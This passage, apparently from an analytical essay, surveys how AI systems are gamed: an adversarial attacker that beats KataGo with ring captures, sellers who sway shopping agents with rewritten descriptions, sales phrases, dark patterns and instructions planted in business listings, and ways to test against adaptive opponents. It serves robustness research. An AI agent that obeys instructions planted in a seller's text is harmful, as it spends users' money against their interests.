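Before each move, KataGo searches possible continuations, and researchers measure this search in "visits". With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, yet it lost 97% of 1,000 games to the attacker. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

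Human amateurs easily beat the attacker, but it wins against KataGo by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online without any computer help. Finding the trick took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one graphics processor, but strong players could then copy it without any more computing.

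KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions that occur during the attack. The original attacker then won almost no games. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In the first, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the second, the researchers built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's usual type caused the vulnerability. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

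| Defence | Search (visits per move) | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, attacker trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

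The defences made attacks harder, especially when combined with more search. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, another attacker beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits, but 27% with 65,536. Defending against a known attacker also took little compute. But KataGo didn't learn a general defence. Most of the new attackers still used rings, in shapes that a human would find no harder to handle than the old ones. The attacker that won 91% instead induces KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit.

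No study since 2025 seems to have shown a Go program that withstands newly trained attackers. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much wider variety of attacks, or updating the program while opponents are still learning how to beat it.

These results show that superhuman average play doesn't prevent easy, repeatable defeats. They are weaker evidence about how often gamers will find such weaknesses elsewhere. Few job applicants can question a copy of the employer's model millions of times, and Wang and colleagues' attacker won only 6% and 4% of games against two other Go programs without retraining. Unlike KataGo, a language model can also follow a written warning about a known trick.

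### AI shoppers and the sellers who write for them

People who try to game language models now have money at stake. In December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to more subscribers. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots can carry out tasks for users, including purchases. They compete with Meta's agent, Muse, and both can access a user's emails, logins and calendar, according to *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026). The more people use the same agent, the more a seller gains from learning what influences its purchases.

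In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) used a mock online shop to measure how much a seller could gain by rewriting a product description. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose among eight products 200 times per category. The researchers then gave another language model the sales figures and told it to rewrite one product's description without inventing features, and the three models chose again. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three quarters of the rewrites made no clear difference, but one raised a mousepad's share by 21.8 points. The seller had only one attempt, and no rival responded.

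Newer models made fewer simple mistakes. When one of several otherwise identical products was 1% cheaper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to choose it in over 63% of trials and GPT-4o in 25%. GPT-4.1 still missed a slightly lower price about 9% of the time. But no seller was trying to mislead the models in these trials, and the researchers didn't test the rewritten descriptions on older models.

An update can also replace one weakness with another. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured products in the bottom row of the page, while the official release favoured the top row. After such a change, sellers have to work out the new bias, and anyone who tested the earlier version has to test again.

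*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study by Bansal, Hua and colleagues, compared models' resistance to manipulation in simulated markets where AI assistants buy from AI-run restaurants and building contractors. Some businesses put false awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals or instructions to the assistants in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to manipulate, and often sent all their payments to the dishonest business when its description contained instructions. The small models came out after GPT-4.1, so newer models aren't necessarily more resistant.

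All the models favored the first offer they received, accepting it in 60–100% of cases and hardly ever accepting the third. Even Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some tests. A business that learned this could exploit it without making false claims, by investing in fast replies instead of better food. But the businesses in the experiment used fixed tactics, so none of them could discover it.

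*DECEPTICON* (2025) tested web agents on dark patterns, page designs that steer users into choices they didn't intend, and found that more capable models weren't necessarily more resistant. The leading agents completed over 99% of the same tasks when the researchers removed the dark patterns.

### What a sales phrase is worth

Several phrases may each get a model to choose a product nearly every time, so counting its choices can hide large differences between them. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) instead measured how much extra a seller could charge. The researchers showed a model two equivalent products, added a phrase to one, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o, the claim that a product was a best seller chosen by over 10,000 customers offset a 12.9% price increase, or about $17 on a $130 item. "Only a few left in stock"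 offset an increase of 1.6%, although GPT-4o chose the product with that phrase 95% of the time when prices were equal.

The table shows the premiums for headphones. The second column shows how often a model chose the more expensive of two identical products when the price difference was 10%.

| Model | Chose the dearer product | #1 best-seller, 100,000 customers | Recommended by experts | "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" |
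|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 21.4% | 19.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 14.0% | 8.4% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku | 18% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 9.3% |

In the last column, the other product said that one in ten buyers returns it, which is the same fact in different words.

The larger model of each pair noticed prices much better, but wasn't always harder to sway. Claude Sonnet's premiums were lower than Haiku's, while GPT-4o's were higher than those of its smaller version. Buecheler and colleagues caution against ranking models by these figures, because in their model of choice

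premium = pull of the phrase / sensitivity to price

A model that is barely sensitive to price will accept a large premium even for a phrase that has little effect on it. This may explain Haiku's higher figures, but not GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was more sensitive to price than its smaller version, so the phrases must have had a stronger effect on it.

The researchers treated every claim as true, and a sensible shopper might pay more for a product that experts recommend. A seller who makes the same claim falsely can collect that premium too. Suppose 10,000 users of one agent each buy headphones, and the agent chooses between two equivalent models. A seller with a phrase worth $17 can charge $17 more and still get half of the sales, earning an extra $85,000. With only 100 such buyers, the extra is $850. A trick that costs $20,000 to find is worth looking for only when many people use the same agent.

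### When sellers respond

In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) measured what changes when sellers can adapt. They simulated a car rental market in which language models played the renters, their assistants and six rental companies. The companies charged a daily rate plus extra fees, and an assistant could cancel an unwanted add-on before its deadline.

Assistants saved renters $13.70 per person per day when the rental companies couldn't change their terms. When the companies could respond, they raised their daily rates and cut their fees, and the saving fell to $8.70. A test that held the companies' terms fixed would therefore have overstated the benefit by more than half. Openly changing a price isn't gaming, but the companies could also obstruct cancellation. In a separate measurement, assistants cancelled 97% of rentals in time under normal conditions,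 but at most 13% when the company accepted cancellations only by phone.

### Judging quality directly

Supporters of greater autonomy can reply that gaming mostly exploits crude cues, and that a better model will judge quality directly. This is convincing when the submission contains the thing being judged. A model that can follow an argument would detect that the gibberish essays that fooled grading programs don't contain one. It could also find the tutorial an applicant copied a portfolio from.

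Often, though, a submission doesn't show the quality the model is trying to judge. However carefully a model reads, it can't tell from a loan application whether the applicant will repay, or from a product description whether the headphones will break. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that simple nudges dominated shopping agents' choices when price and ratings didn't distinguish the products. A more capable agent can look for other evidence, such as independent product tests, which sellers find harder to influence. This is probably the best reason to expect more capable models to be harder to game. It also fits Hardt's result that retraining can recover a stable signal if the model has access to one.

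Gamers get better models too. Pages that GPT-5-mini had rewritten beat those by an older model in AI answers, and a job applicant can use the same model as the employer. Suppose an upgrade cuts a trick's chance of success from 40% to 20%, but the gamer's own upgrade produces three different tricks for the price of one. If one success is enough and the tricks work independently, the gamer now succeeds with probability

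1 − 0.8³ = 0.49

which is higher than before. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) makes a related point about experiments that hold computing power fixed. Many attacks work better with more of it, so a larger model's success against a fixed attack says little about what happens when both sides grow. The comparisons of models in ranking résumés and in GEO-BENCH have this limitation as well.

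### The comparison with people

People are easy to game too. Recruiters fell for padded résumés long before language models existed, and human traders can misread a false order. An operator who replaces a model with a person may replace one set of weaknesses with another. If gaming raises a model's error rate from 5% to 15% and a recruiter's from 18% to 20%, the model is easier to game but still makes fewer mistakes.

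*SusBench* (2025) compared 29 people with five AI agents on websites to which the researchers had added dark patterns. Overall, the agents avoided the patterns about as well as the people did, but the two groups were vulnerable to different ones. The difference is much larger in Go, where amateurs who would lose every normal game to KataGo can beat the attacking program that defeats it. A person and a model may therefore work better together than alone, if each catches tricks that work on the other.

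Average error rates don't show whether different decision-makers make the same errors. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) points out that AI agents show their biases uniformly and consistently. Suppose a trick works on 10 of 100 recruiters at different companies. An applicant who uses it gains a little and can't tell which recruiters it will work on. If all 100 companies use the same model, a trick that works at one may work at all of them. On the other hand, the developer can correct every copy of the model with one update, which is much faster than retraining 100 recruiters.

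### Testing with opponents who adapt

A better test would let opponents change their tactics after seeing the system's decisions. It should compare error rates on the same task with honest inputs, with opponents who use fixed tactics, and with opponents who adapt. The difference between the first two rates shows how well the system handles known tricks, and the difference between the last two shows how much adaptation raises the error rate.

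The test should also report how the error rate grows with the opponents' effort, including how many decisions they see and how good a model they use. In Go, the same defended program lost 81% of games at one level of search and 4% at another, so a single figure could make it look either weak or strong. The test should also include opponents the system hasn't trained against. After nine rounds of training, KataGo could beat every attacker it had trained against, but it could not beat the next new attacker.

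Testers should try tactics together as well as separately, because *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) found that some patterns that never worked alone worked in combination. They should also check whether other people can easily copy a successful trick, as Go players did, because that determines how far it will spread.

A fair comparison would require people to do the same task against opponents who adapt to them. *Nudging Decision Models* (2026) gives AI models a grocery-shopping task from an earlier experiment with people, but its nudges, such as a preselected product, do not adapt to the shopper. An operator would also have to repeat the test after each major update to the system or to the tools people use to game it.

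Even this test can't prove that a system is safe. If an opponent succeeds, the worst-case error is at least as high as the error they caused, but an opponent who fails may just have stopped too early. The argument from gaming is therefore correct that high-stakes decisions need some protection that doesn't depend on the test score.

According to Huang and Xiao, at least one agent already in use asks the user to approve each purchase, but this provides only part of that protection. The user can reject an absurd price, but may not know that the agent passed over a better product because of a sales phrase. A spending limit of, for example, $50 a month caps what the user can lose to sellers' tricks each month, whatever the agent's error rate and even if the user notices nothing. An employer can't cap the harm to a rejected applicant in the same way, so it has more reason to have someone review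 the rejections.
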